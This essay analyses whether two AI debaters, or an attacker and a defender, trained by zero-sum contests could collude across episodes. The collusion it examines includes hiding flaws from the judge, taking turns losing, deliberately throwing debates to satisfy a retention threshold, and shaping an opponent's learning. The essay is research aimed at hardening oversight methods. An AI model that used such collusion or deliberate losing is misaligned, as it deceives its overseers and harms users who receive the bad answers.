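# Zero-sum training and the next episode: when AI opponents have reason to cooperate

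## Training by contest, and why the next round matters

Debate trains AI systems by having two copies of a model argue against each other before a judge, and the copy the judge prefers earns the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Debate is an adversarial training method, as is training an attacking model against a defending one. In all such methods, the trainer scores each contest so that one side's gain is the other's loss. This makes the two sides opponents during a contest, but it is less clear that they remain opponents when they expect another contest afterwards.

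In the 2018 proposal's example, a user asks where to go on vacation. One copy of the model, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time, which puts her ahead until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. When the exchange reaches its limit, the judge picks a winner. In the simplest scoring, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1.

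In a typical debate, two agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, and a judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Irving and colleagues let each agent choose its own answer, even the same one as its opponent, so neither has to defend a false answer. Some later experiments don't allow this choice. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), both debaters read a text and argue for opposing answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only the transcript. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater a statement to defend for three rounds, describes winning as the primary objective, and forbids conceding.

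Zero-sum training rewards each debater for finding flaws in the other's argument. The judge in the vacation debate knows nothing about passport delays, but Alice does, and she has a reason to mention them because Bob's loss is her gain. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who expects a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides for honesty but decided that it would make things worse, because the trainer has no definition of honesty to score against and the two agents could collude on statements that sound consistent but are both false.

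A mathematical example from the same paper shows why the judge needs Bob to challenge false claims. Alice claims to know how many primes there are among the first 2^20 numbers (about a million), too many for the judge to check. She must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after twenty challenges a single number remains, which the judge can test. With optimal play on both sides, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, roughly those that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But if Bob doesn't challenge a false total, the judge never gets a single number to test.

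For years the evidence on debate came mostly from small games and from models not trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a large Google DeepMind model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who critiques her solution. A weaker model judged each exchange by voting eight times. Alice's reward was her share of the votes and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and him 0.25. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With a critic, peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher (roughly 74.7% against 72.6%) and held up for much longer. The gain at the peak is small, and the researchers had to cap the length of the critiques to get it, but opposed rewards do seem to provide some of the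 benefit intended in the 2018 proposal.

### The terms

A *zero-sum game* is one in which the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Etessami (2026) writes this as u₁ + u₂ = 0 in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*. A debate scored +1 and −1 is an example. The rewards that Kenton and colleagues used add up to 1 instead, but this makes no strategic difference, because doubling each reward and subtracting 1 makes them add up to zero. Rewards of 0.75 and 0.25, for example, become 0.5 and −0.5. Because the sum is the same in every outcome, the two debaters never both prefer one ending of a single debate to another.

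The *value* of such a game is the payoff that a side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Take matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each show a coin; Even wins a point from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins a point from Even if they differ. Predictable play is hopeless. If neither player may randomise, as Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, points out, the one who has to go first gets −1 and the one who can respond gets +1. Now let Even show heads with probability p. Against an opponent who shows heads, Even expects

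p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and against one who shows tails, 1 − 2p. One of these numbers is negative unless p is one half, and then both are 0. So Even can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing the coin, Odd can do the same, and the value of the game is 0. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value: the most that one side can guarantee itself is exactly the least to which the other can hold it.

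Unlike matching pennies, a debate can favor one side, which may have the better answer or the last word. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, prove that the value of the game is 0 whenever the players' positions are interchangeable. A trainer can make them interchangeable by assigning sides with a coin toss, so that neither debater has an advantage before the toss.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss their coins. Etessami shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that guarantee both sides the value of the game. All equilibria therefore give each player the same payoff, so the players can't both gain by moving from one equilibrium to another.

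In machine learning, an *episode* is one unit of training that ends with a reward. Here it is one debate, from question to verdict, and the next debate starts afresh with another question. Designers choose where an episode ends, and *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes their choice from the period over which training actually pressures a model to optimise. A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a payoff one round later counts compared with the same payoff now. If a debater's discount factor is 0, later debates count for nothing. If it is 0.9, a win worth 1 now is worth 0.9 in the next debate and 0.81 in the one after.

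In *self-play* an agent trains against a copy or an earlier version of itself, as the best Go and chess programs did. Irving and colleagues favour it because it keeps the debaters evenly matched, since an Alice much stronger than Bob might tell lies he could not refute. In the DeepMind experiment a single model played both roles and was trained on its debates in both. Neither role could see the other's private reasoning.

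A *policy gradient* is a training rule that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them in the episode. Suppose a debater that notices a flaw mentions it half the time. In one episode it mentions the flaw, wins, and receives +1. Under a simple version of the rule, with a step size of 0.1 and an average reward so far of 0, the probability of mentioning such a flaw rises from 50% to about 52.5%. If the debater had kept quiet, lost, and received −1, the rule would have made silence less likely, which would have produced the same shift. Training consists of thousands of these small updates.

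### Reward, reinforced behaviour and goal

People who call a debate zero-sum may be describing the reward that the trainer assigns, the behaviour that training reinforces, or what the trained agent wants, if it wants anything. One of these can easily be zero-sum when the others are not.

The trainer writes the reward into the code. If one player receives r and the other receives 1 − r, the rewards always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum. The theorems about debate concern these coded rewards. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for example, the first player's payoff is the probability that a verifier accepts, and the second player's is one minus that probability. The paper proves that under a suitable protocol the debater arguing for the correct answer can always expect the larger payoff, and it offers this result as a justification for training by self-play.

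But a policy gradient strengthens whatever behaviour happened to come before the reward, even when the players' rewards are opposed. When Kenton and colleagues ran early versions of their experiment without a word limit, the judge was biased towards length, so the rewards reinforced verbosity. Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost all prompts.

That long-winded critic may want to win, to impress judges, or just to produce long critiques. It may also have only a set of habits and nothing that deserves to be called a goal. All of these would have earned the same score in training, but they would lead to different conduct once circumstances changed. The essay *Two notions of a goal* calls the output of the reward function the "success metric" and what the learned policy pursues its "target states". Optimising for a success metric typically produces target states, but nothing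 guarantees that the two coincide.

How far apart they can drift is disputed. On one view, reward in a policy gradient is only a multiplier on past actions, and no term in the formula makes the agent want reward. An objection in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* is that this view fails even for policy gradients, because training can produce a network that itself learns while it runs, which is called meta-learning. The formula can't settle the dispute, because it describes how the weights change but not what sort of agent results.

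There is some evidence that debate rewards strongly influence behaviour, at least. The DeepMind group also prompted its model to be misaligned, and training still raised its accuracy, with debate doing better than the baseline without a critic. This is encouraging, but an aim given in a prompt is a weak substitute for one produced by training.

So the reward is provably zero-sum, but we can only hope that the copies' goals are too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) acknowledges that debate yields aligned agents only if training converges to an equilibrium in which both copies try to help the user. If the copies care about something that the judge's verdict does not measure, their payoffs may not add up to zero even though their rewards do.

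### A flaw left unmentioned

In another version of Alice and Bob's debate, there is no expedited passport service. Bob recommends Bali. Alice knows that the user can't get there, but she says nothing. Bob wins, and the user books a trip they can't take. The next debate is about two pension plans. Bob notices a ruinous exit fee in the plan Alice recommends, and now he keeps quiet.

Each debater has one win and one loss, which is what evenly matched debaters would average over two debates if they both tried as hard as they could. The trainer's records show two ordinary debates, each with rewards that add up to zero, but the user has had two bad answers. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters would collude in a game that rewards both sides at once, so they kept the game zero-sum. Here the agents would collude across debates, if they ever colluded at all.

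They considered agents who carry information over from past debates, but dismissed the problem in a sentence. Because the games are zero-sum, they argued, optimal play does not change, and a strategy that treats each debate as separate does at least as well as any equilibrium of the repeated game. Other people have concluded that debate is safe only with myopic debaters, who care about nothing beyond the current debate. The two views can't both be right about the same agents, and asking two questions separately helps show where they disagree.

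One question is whether agents who look ahead would gain anything by each staying silent in exchange for the other's silence. This is a game theory question about what the agents would do, given their goals and discount factors. The answer may well depend on whether they want only to win debates or also want something else.

The other question is whether training produces agents who look ahead at all, which game theory doesn't address. In the policy-gradient example, if a debater keeps quiet about a flaw and loses, training immediately makes it a little less likely to keep quiet again. The win that repays the favour comes in another debate, which has a separate update.

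## Repeating a zero-sum game between two players

Irving and colleagues' claim that repetition changes nothing would be false for many games that aren't zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, repetition can lead the two players to cooperate, but only because they can both gain by cooperating.

### Cooperation under threat

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

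Now let the same two people play round after round, with no last round in sight and a common discount factor δ. Each follows a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiply both totals by 1 − δ, and cooperation is at least as good when

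3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ,

which means when δ is at least 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting only 14. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67, so the threat isn't enough. The threat is credible, because once both players are defecting, neither can gain by going back to cooperation alone.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) uses a lopsided version in which mutual cooperation pays each player 5, while mutual defection pays the first player 4 and the second 2. A player who defects alone gets 9 if it is the first player and 7 if it is the second. Under grim trigger, the first player needs a discount factor of at least 0.8 to keep cooperating, while the second needs only 0.4. Dasgupta and Ghosh remark that repetition is a much more believable source of cooperation when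 the required discount factor is 0.7 than when it is 0.9999. The players also need some idea of each other's patience, a problem studied in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014).

Grim trigger is one application of the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it on average by mixing the outcomes of the one-round game. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them. In the version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986, if the players are patient enough, any feasible pair that gives both strictly more than their minmax payoffs is the average payoff of some equilibrium with credible threats. In the dilemma above, the minmax payoff is 1, so patient players can sustain 3 each, 2 each, or an unfair split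 such as 3.5 and 2. Defecting forever also remains an equilibrium however patient they are, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will cooperate.

### Nothing to take away

The feasible payoffs of a zero-sum game lie on a straight line when Alice's payoff is plotted against Bob's. For a debate scored +1 and −1, the line runs from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). If the value of the game is 0, the only point on that line that gives both players at least 0 is (0, 0). No point gives both of them more, so the folk theorem does not provide an equilibrium in which both do better.

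A direct argument gives the same result. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same discount factor, as two copies of one model presumably would. Whatever Alice wins in a round, Bob loses, and both discount that amount equally, so their discounted totals also add up to 0. Alice can secure a total of at least 0 by playing, in every round, the strategy that guarantees her the value of that round, whatever Bob remembers or threatens. Bob can do the same. Since both totals are at least 0 and they add up to 0, both must be 0.

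Grim trigger works in the prisoner's dilemma because a player who is getting 3 would get less once punished. In a zero-sum game, the worst lasting punishment Bob can inflict on Alice is to hold her to the value of the game, and in equilibrium she already gets no more than that.

In the bargain over the vacation and pension plans, Alice keeps quiet in the first debate and Bob returns the favor in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, Alice's total is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, while an honest fight in both debates would give her an average of 0. Bob would come out 0.1 ahead if he kept his side of the bargain. But by the time of the pension debate he has already won the first, and keeping quiet would mean giving up a point he could fight for. Alice can see this from the start. If she has already spotted a winning flaw in Bob's argument, staying silent hurts her even more, because it turns a win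 into a loss.

Carmona (2003), in *Equilibrium Outcomes of Repeated Two-Person, Zero-Sum Games*, gives a short proof of a stronger result, that in an equilibrium with credible threats, the players must play an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round, so they can't take turns losing. If Bob's play in some round let Alice win more than 0 on average, she could take that gain and then play safe forever, for a total above 0 from that round on. Her equilibrium total from that round on is exactly 0, so she would deviate. Carmona describes the result for players who discount in the ordinary way as part of game theory's oral tradition. His version also covers players whose preferences shift over time, as long as the two players' valuations of the whole game still cancel in every period. They might not cancel if a player's payoff were not linear in reward, or if a third party cared about the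 result.

The argument requires every round to count. If Alice and Bob cared only about their average result over an endless series, no single debate would affect that average, and they could take turns losing forever. Neither could raise their own average above 0 by breaking the pattern, provided the other responded by playing safe. Both would average 0 with or without this pact, so neither would gain or lose by it.

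### Unequal patience

So far the two players have shared a discount factor. If their discount factors differ, one player's loss need not equal the other's gain, even when every round is zero-sum. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that such players can both benefit from trading payoffs across time, much as a lender and a borrower can.

Two players' discount factors can differ because one is less likely to stay in the game, even if both are equally patient. A player who has a 90% chance of still being in the game after each round expects the same total as one who is certain to continue but discounts by 0.9. An agent that expects its trainers to retire it soon is therefore, in effect, impatient. Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, study players who join and leave a game at different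 times. These players can trade payoffs even when their discount factors are identical, because a player who is about to leave weighs the coming rounds differently from one who has just arrived.

Suppose an impatient player has a discount factor of 0.5 and a patient player has one of 0.9. They agree that the impatient player will win this round and the patient player will win the next two.

| Round | Impatient player's payoff | Its worth at the start | Patient player's payoff | Its worth at the start |
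|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.9 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.25 | +1 | +0.81 |
| Total | | +0.25 | | +0.71 |

Both totals are positive, although the payoffs in each row add up to zero. Both players would be better off than if they fought every round for an average of 0.

The gains can be large. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, consider an endless series of identical prizes, each of which goes to either a patient or an impatient player. If the whole series is worth 1 to each player, tossing a coin for every prize gives each of them 0.5 on average. If instead the impatient player takes the first two prizes and the patient player takes the rest, the impatient player gets 0.75 with a discount factor of 0.5, and the patient player gets 0.81 with a discount factor of 0.9. Salonen and Vartiainen deliberately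 study only which divisions are possible, not whether the players would stick to them.

The players wouldn't keep to the three-round deal. After round 0, the impatient player has won once and is supposed to lose the next two rounds. Counted from round 1, those losses are worth −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the player can secure 0 by fighting, so it breaks the deal. That leaves the patient player with an uncompensated loss from round 0. Expecting this, the patient player refuses to lose round 0, and the deal never starts. The division of prizes has the same defect. Once the impatient player has its two prizes, it gets nothing more under the plan, while contesting the remaining prizes would give it half of them on average.

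Trades like these can work when the game is not zero-sum. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023), pairs of people played a game in which they had to choose matching actions to earn anything. One match paid 6 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other paid the reverse. In one version, with 60 participants, one member of each pair (the impatient player) had a 30% chance of continuing after each round, and the other (the patient player) had a 90% chance. The pairs could chat before they started. In nearly all of these games, the impatient player took the 6 for the first two or three rounds, and the patient player took it from then on. The plan that maximizes the players' combined payoff gives the impatient player exactly two rounds.

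The people in this experiment kept to a trade that the zero-sum players would abandon. When the impatient player's turn to concede arrives, going along still yields 1 in each round, whereas choosing the other action yields nothing unless the partner switches too. In a zero-sum game, the conceding player would get −1 in each round but can average 0 by playing to win. Lehrer and Pauzner found that, in general, some trades that leave both players better off at the start can't be sustained in equilibrium, no matter how patient the players are. In a zero-sum game between two fully informed players, no such trade can be sustained.

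### Why no trade survives

A short calculation shows that, for any fixed path of play, spreading small concessions over hundreds of rounds works no better than one big favour.

Let xₜ be the impatient player's payoff in round t, and let d₁ and d₂ be the discount factors of the impatient and the patient player, so that d₁ is smaller than d₂. Let Tₜ be the impatient player's continuation payoff, which is what the rest of the game is worth to that player, counted from round t. Then

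Tₜ = xₜ + d₁Tₜ₊₁,

and so xₜ = Tₜ − d₁Tₜ₊₁. The patient player applies the larger discount factor to the same stream of payoffs. Put the expression for xₜ into x₀ + d₂x₁ + d₂²x₂ + … and collect the terms. At the patient player's discount factor, the stream is worth

T₀ + (d₂ − d₁)(T₁ + d₂T₂ + d₂²T₃ + …).

The patient player actually receives the negative of this amount, since it loses whatever the other player wins.

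The impatient player can abandon the plan at any round and secure 0, so it will keep to the plan only if every Tₜ is at least 0. Since d₂ − d₁ is positive, every term in the expression is then at least 0, and the patient player, whose payoff is the negative of the expression, gets 0 or less. But the patient player can also secure 0 by fighting from the start, so the expression must equal 0. This requires every Tₜ to be 0, which means every xₜ is 0 too and neither player concedes anything.

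The three-round deal shows where the patient player's gain was coming from. There T₀ = 0.25, T₁ = −1.5 and T₂ = −1, and the expression comes to

0.25 + 0.4 × (−1.5 − 0.9) = −0.71,

which is the patient player's +0.71 with the sign reversed. All of that gain comes from the two rounds in which the impatient player would rather leave.

Another way to reach the conclusion doesn't depend on which player is more patient. Write Sₜ for the patient player's continuation payoff, so that Sₜ = −xₜ + d₂Sₜ₊₁. Add the two players' continuation payoffs together, and the current round cancels:

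Tₜ + Sₜ = d₁Tₜ₊₁ + d₂Sₜ₊₁.

If neither continuation payoff is ever negative and neither discount factor exceeds 0.9, the joint surplus today is at most 0.9 times the joint surplus tomorrow. A surplus of 0.1 at the start would therefore have to grow to more than 19 by round 50. But with stakes of 1, the rest of the game is never worth more than 2 to the impatient player or 10 to the patient one, so the joint surplus can't exceed 12. Any positive surplus would eventually pass this limit, so the players can't have one. The same reasoning works when discount factors change from round to round, as long as they stay below some fixed number smaller than 1.

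Carmona and Carvalho (2016), in *Repeated two-person zero-sum games with unequal discounting and private monitoring*, prove the general result. The players' discount factors may differ and vary over time, and each player may have only private, imperfect evidence of what the other has done (private monitoring). In every sequential equilibrium, where players act optimally at each point given what they have seen and reasonably believe, each player still gets the minmax payoff of the one-round game. In each round, the players' expectations of each other's actions must also form a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

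Debate involves private monitoring, because when Bob fails to mention a flaw in Alice's argument, she can't tell whether he is doing her a favour or didn't notice it. In games where players gain by cooperating, such doubt makes cheating harder to detect and punish. Carmona and Carvalho's result shows that if two opponents care only about the score, the doubt can't help them reach an arrangement that would collapse if both could see everything. This holds even though each debater notices different flaws in each new debate. A debater can adopt a rule for what to do with whatever it notices, and the rule that secures the value in one debate secures it in the next.

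### A secret that lasts

The situation is different when one player has a secret that lasts from round to round. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play one of two equally likely games, and only Alice knows which. In each round, she chooses top or bottom while Bob chooses left or right. In the first game, Bob owes her 1 whenever the choices are top and left. In the second, he owes her 1 whenever they are bottom and right. Otherwise he owes nothing. Bob sees Alice's choices but doesn't learn what he owes until the end.

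Alice can use her knowledge immediately by choosing top in the first game and bottom in the second. Bob can only guess, so she wins 1/2 on average in the first round. But if Bob knows her strategy, he can tell from her choice which game they are playing, and he never has to lose again. Alternatively, she can ignore what she knows and toss a coin in every round, which wins her an average of 1/4 per round indefinitely. Alice would prefer the first plan if she is impatient and the second if she is patient. Bob's patience likewise determines which plan he fears more.

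The proofs above relied on both players being able to secure 0 at every point. Here the amount each can secure depends on how patient they are and on how much Bob has learned. With unequal discount factors, the two guaranteed amounts need not sum to zero. That might leave room for a bargain, though this small game doesn't prove that one would hold.

Lehrer and Yariv (1999), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, studied repeated zero-sum games in which one player has private information and the players discount future payoffs at different rates. The payoffs of the repeated game are then typically not zero-sum. As both players become extremely patient, the equilibrium payoffs sometimes approach the zero-sum result, depending on how patient the players are relative to each other. Lehrer and Yariv give conditions that guarantee this. They also give examples that violate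 the conditions and have "cooperative" equilibria whose payoffs stay clearly away from zero-sum even in the limit.

The exception requires both unequal patience and information that only one player has. Two copies of the same model, trained on the same debates, probably differ little in patience or information. An attacking model and a defending model that trainers build separately could easily differ in both, for instance if only the attacker knew of a lasting weakness in the defender. Lehrer and Yariv show that cooperative equilibria exist under these conditions, but they don't show that two learning systems would reach one in practice.

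### Opponents who learn

Equilibrium theory describes players who already respond optimally to each other. Models in training often don't, and an agent that understands how its opponent learns may be able to steer it, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. The usual target is a naive learner, which adjusts its behaviour without considering how the other agent is learning from one episode to the next.

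The early landmark was *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA. An ordinary learner looks for the change in its own parameters, θ₁, that most improves its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent improves

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

instead, where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends partly on what the LOLA agent does now, so the agent can choose its behaviour for the lesson it teaches as well as for the immediate payoff.

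Two LOLA agents trained against each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma arrived at tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player −3. Two tit-for-tat players therefore lose an average of 1 each per round, half of what they would lose if both always defected. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends this line of research to language models, counts the result among the method's notable successes.

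LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when the opponent is another LOLA agent. As *LOQA* (2024) recounts, a successor called COLA tried to remove this inconsistency, and another, called SOS, blended LOLA with a more stable method. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), or M-FOS, uses one learner to play the game and a second, higher-level learner to optimise the long-run effect on how the opponent learns.

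A player can also steer an opponent unfairly, even in the prisoner's dilemma. The M-FOS paper points to Press and Dyson's 2012 discovery that a player can extort a learning opponent. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, an extorter can cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after cooperating alone and 7/26 after defecting alone, and always defect after both defected. Against an opponent who always defects, both players soon get 1 a round. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extorter eventually cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, averaging 41/11 (about 3.73) to its victim's 21/11 (about 1.91). The victim therefore does better by always cooperating than by always defecting, but the extorter's gain over 1 a round is three times as large.

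Even extortion depends on a surplus, because the victim has to gain something from going along. If the extorter's average payoff must be three times the victim's and the two must add up to zero, both averages are zero. LOLA, M-FOS and the method in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) were all tested on iterated matching pennies, which is zero-sum. The game is a useful contrast to games with a surplus because no learning rule can discover mutually profitable cooperation in it.

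Shaping can still make one side win a zero-sum game, at least for a while. Suppose Odd, who wants the coins to differ, always shows the side that would have won the previous round, which is the opposite of whatever Even showed last. Even can then match Odd's coin every time by alternating heads and tails. Odd loses a point every round from then on, but could stop the losses at any moment by tossing the coin instead of choosing a side.

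Trained agents exploit one another in a similar way, though less completely. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019, since revised to include newer methods) reports tests in iterated matching pennies against fixed opponents, naive learners and learners that reason about the other player. An agent that ignored its opponent's learning exploited none of them. Agents that modelled the opponent could score above the game's value of 0, and one was reported to score +0.14. In these tests, no fixed depth of reasoning about the opponent was best against everyone. In the game of Chicken, which isn't zero-sum, an agent that prevailed over one adaptive learner clashed with LOQA, a shaping method developed after LOLA.

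These games have only two moves and are much simpler than an argument about a pension plan, but they show how learners can depart from the theory without agreeing to cooperate. A debater that had learned to shape its opponent might get it to keep quiet about flaws, which would harm the user just as a bargain would. Debaters that exchange favours win equally often, whereas one that exploits its opponent's learning wins more than its share, which a trainer can see in the rewards.

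## What gives opponents a shared interest

Alice and Bob can't profit from taking turns as long as they want only reward, value every win equally, and can gain only what the other loses. If any of these assumptions fails, a deal may become worthwhile for both of them, though they still may not keep it.

Sometimes the trainer creates the shared interest by accident. Kovařík (2020), in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, imagines a debater who has found a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if the rules penalise both sides for confusing the judge.

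To see why, suppose that the debate is otherwise even, a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and a debater who mentions the flaw wins 55% of the time when the judge isn't confused. With draws worth 0, speaking earns

0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09

on average, while silence earns 0. If confusion costs each side 1, speaking earns 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01. The debater now keeps quiet for its own sake, in a single debate, without any promise from its opponent.

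A trainer might adopt such a rule to discourage muddled exchanges. Kovařík argues that any departure from fully opposed rewards is likely to make debaters weigh exposing a flaw against protecting the total they share. The same worry applies to extra reward terms in red-team training. He suggests testing a proposed rule by imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people.

### When one win is enough

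The agents' payoffs may not sum to zero even if their rewards do. Suppose Alice and Bob will have two evenly matched debates, and the trainer will keep any agent that wins at least one. Each agent wants only to stay. If both try to win every debate, each has a 1/4 chance of losing both, so each stays with probability 3/4. If they take turns winning, both are certain to stay.

In the bargain over the vacation and pension plans, Bob had to give up a point to keep his side of the deal. Here, whoever wins the first debate is already safe and loses nothing by throwing the second. Neither Alice nor Bob has to do the other a favour first, because both can try as hard as they like to win the first debate, and the winner can then let the other win the second.

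The winner doesn't gain anything by throwing the second debate, though, so even a slight liking for extra wins would make it fight on. Repetition can supply the missing reason. Suppose the trainer reviews the agents after every two debates and, instead of removing those that fail, gives a bonus worth 1 to each that passes. Suppose also that each win is worth 1 in itself. An agent that fights on after winning the first debate gains half a win on average, or 0.5. If its opponent notices and never does it a favour again, the agent will pass only 3/4 of its later reviews. With a discount factor of 0.9 from one review to the next, this costs it

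0.25 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2.25,

so it does better to keep the deal.

The same strategy works over longer series. Suppose an agent must win at least half of 1,000 evenly matched debates to be kept. If both agents play honestly, each has about a 51% chance of being kept. But the first agent to reach 500 wins can deliberately lose the remaining debates, so the other finishes with exactly 500 and both are kept. If the threshold is only 450 wins, each agent already has a more than 99.9% chance of being kept under honest play, so they have almost nothing to gain from a deal. Population-based training, in which a trainer copies the best agents and drops the worst, could create thresholds of this kind.

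A demanding threshold can have the same effect. If an agent must win both of two debates to earn a promotion, honest play gives each agent a 1/4 chance. But the loser of the first debate can no longer earn the promotion. If it deliberately loses the second debate too, the winner is certain to be promoted, so each agent starts with a 1/2 chance.

In all these cases the payoff isn't linear in the number of wins. The essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* points out that a game can be zero-sum in money or power but far from zero-sum in what the players want. Players can also be completely opposed when their payoffs don't add up to a constant. If Alice came to care 100 times as much about winning and Bob's payoffs stayed the same, the sum would vary, but every change that helped her would still hurt him. Their payoffs, plotted against each other, would still lie on a straight line sloping downwards.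 The payoffs in the first retention example don't lie on such a line, because the trainer can keep Alice alone, Bob alone, or both.

Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, call a two-player game strictly competitive if any change of strategies either leaves both expected payoffs unchanged or raises one and lowers the other. They prove that every such game is a zero-sum game with one player's payoffs rescaled or shifted by a constant. In any other two-player game, some change of strategies helps one player without hurting the other. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace the result about strictly competitive games back to Luce and Raiffa in 1957 and prove a more general version.

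How much opponents can gain from a deal depends on how nonlinear their payoff is over the amount at stake. A comment on *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* uses money as an example. Someone with £100 may feel quite differently about a sure £50 and a 50% chance of £100, while someone with £10,000 will hardly care which they get. Similarly, debaters whose interest in reward levelled off gradually over thousands of debates would gain little from a deal covering two debates. The retention rule makes the gain large because a single win decides whether a debater is retained.

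### A third competitor

In a zero-sum game with three or more players, two of them can still share an interest. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* notes that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a suitable third player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the third player could be a banker who pays the other two whatever they earn. The payoffs then add up to zero, but the two prisoners have as much reason to cooperate as before.

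Trainers can create a similar situation by ranking several agents against one another. Suppose A, B and C each play the others once, and both players in each game are equally likely to win. The player with the most wins comes first, and players who tie for first share the prize equally. A and B play each other last, when they already know how each did against C.

If C has beaten both A and B, C has already won. If C has lost to both, the last game decides which of them comes first, and they are true opponents. But suppose C beat A and lost to B. The last game then determines each player's share of first place as follows.

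| Last game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B wins | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average if both try | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If A throws the game, A gives up 1/6 and B gains 1/3. The extra comes from C.

Now suppose A and B agree before the tournament that if exactly one of them loses to C, that player will throw the last game. Under honest play, each of the three has a 1/3 chance of coming first. Under the agreement, C comes first only by winning both games, which happens with probability 1/4. A and B share the rest equally, so each has a 3/8 chance.

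Both gain by making this agreement, but in a single tournament they wouldn't keep it. The player who has to throw the last game gives up a 1/6 chance of first place and gets nothing back. If the same three players meet in tournament after tournament, keeping the agreement is worth an extra 3/8 − 1/3 = 1/24 in each later one. With a discount factor of δ between tournaments, the player keeps its word if

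(1/24) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/6,

which means that δ must be at least 0.8. This assumes B can tell whether A is trying. If B can judge only by the result, A might try, lose anyway, and escape suspicion, so the required discount factor rises to 8/9, or about 0.89.

The gain depends on what A and B know before the last game. If A promised at the start to lose to B whatever happened, their combined chance of first place would stay at 2/3, the same as under honest play. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, make a similar point about knockout tournaments. If every game is even, two players gain nothing by fixing their match in advance, because whichever of them goes through has the same chance of winning the tournament.

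The 1982 football World Cup shows how much the timing of matches can matter. When West Germany met Austria in the last match of their group, both teams knew all the other results. As Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) recount in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, a draw or a loss would have eliminated West Germany, and a heavy defeat would have eliminated Austria. West Germany scored early, both teams more or less stopped trying, and Algeria was eliminated. A narrow West German win put both teams through, so neither had to trust the other to repay a favour. Organisers now schedule the last two matches in each group at the same time. A trainer could similarly keep agents from learning the current standings.

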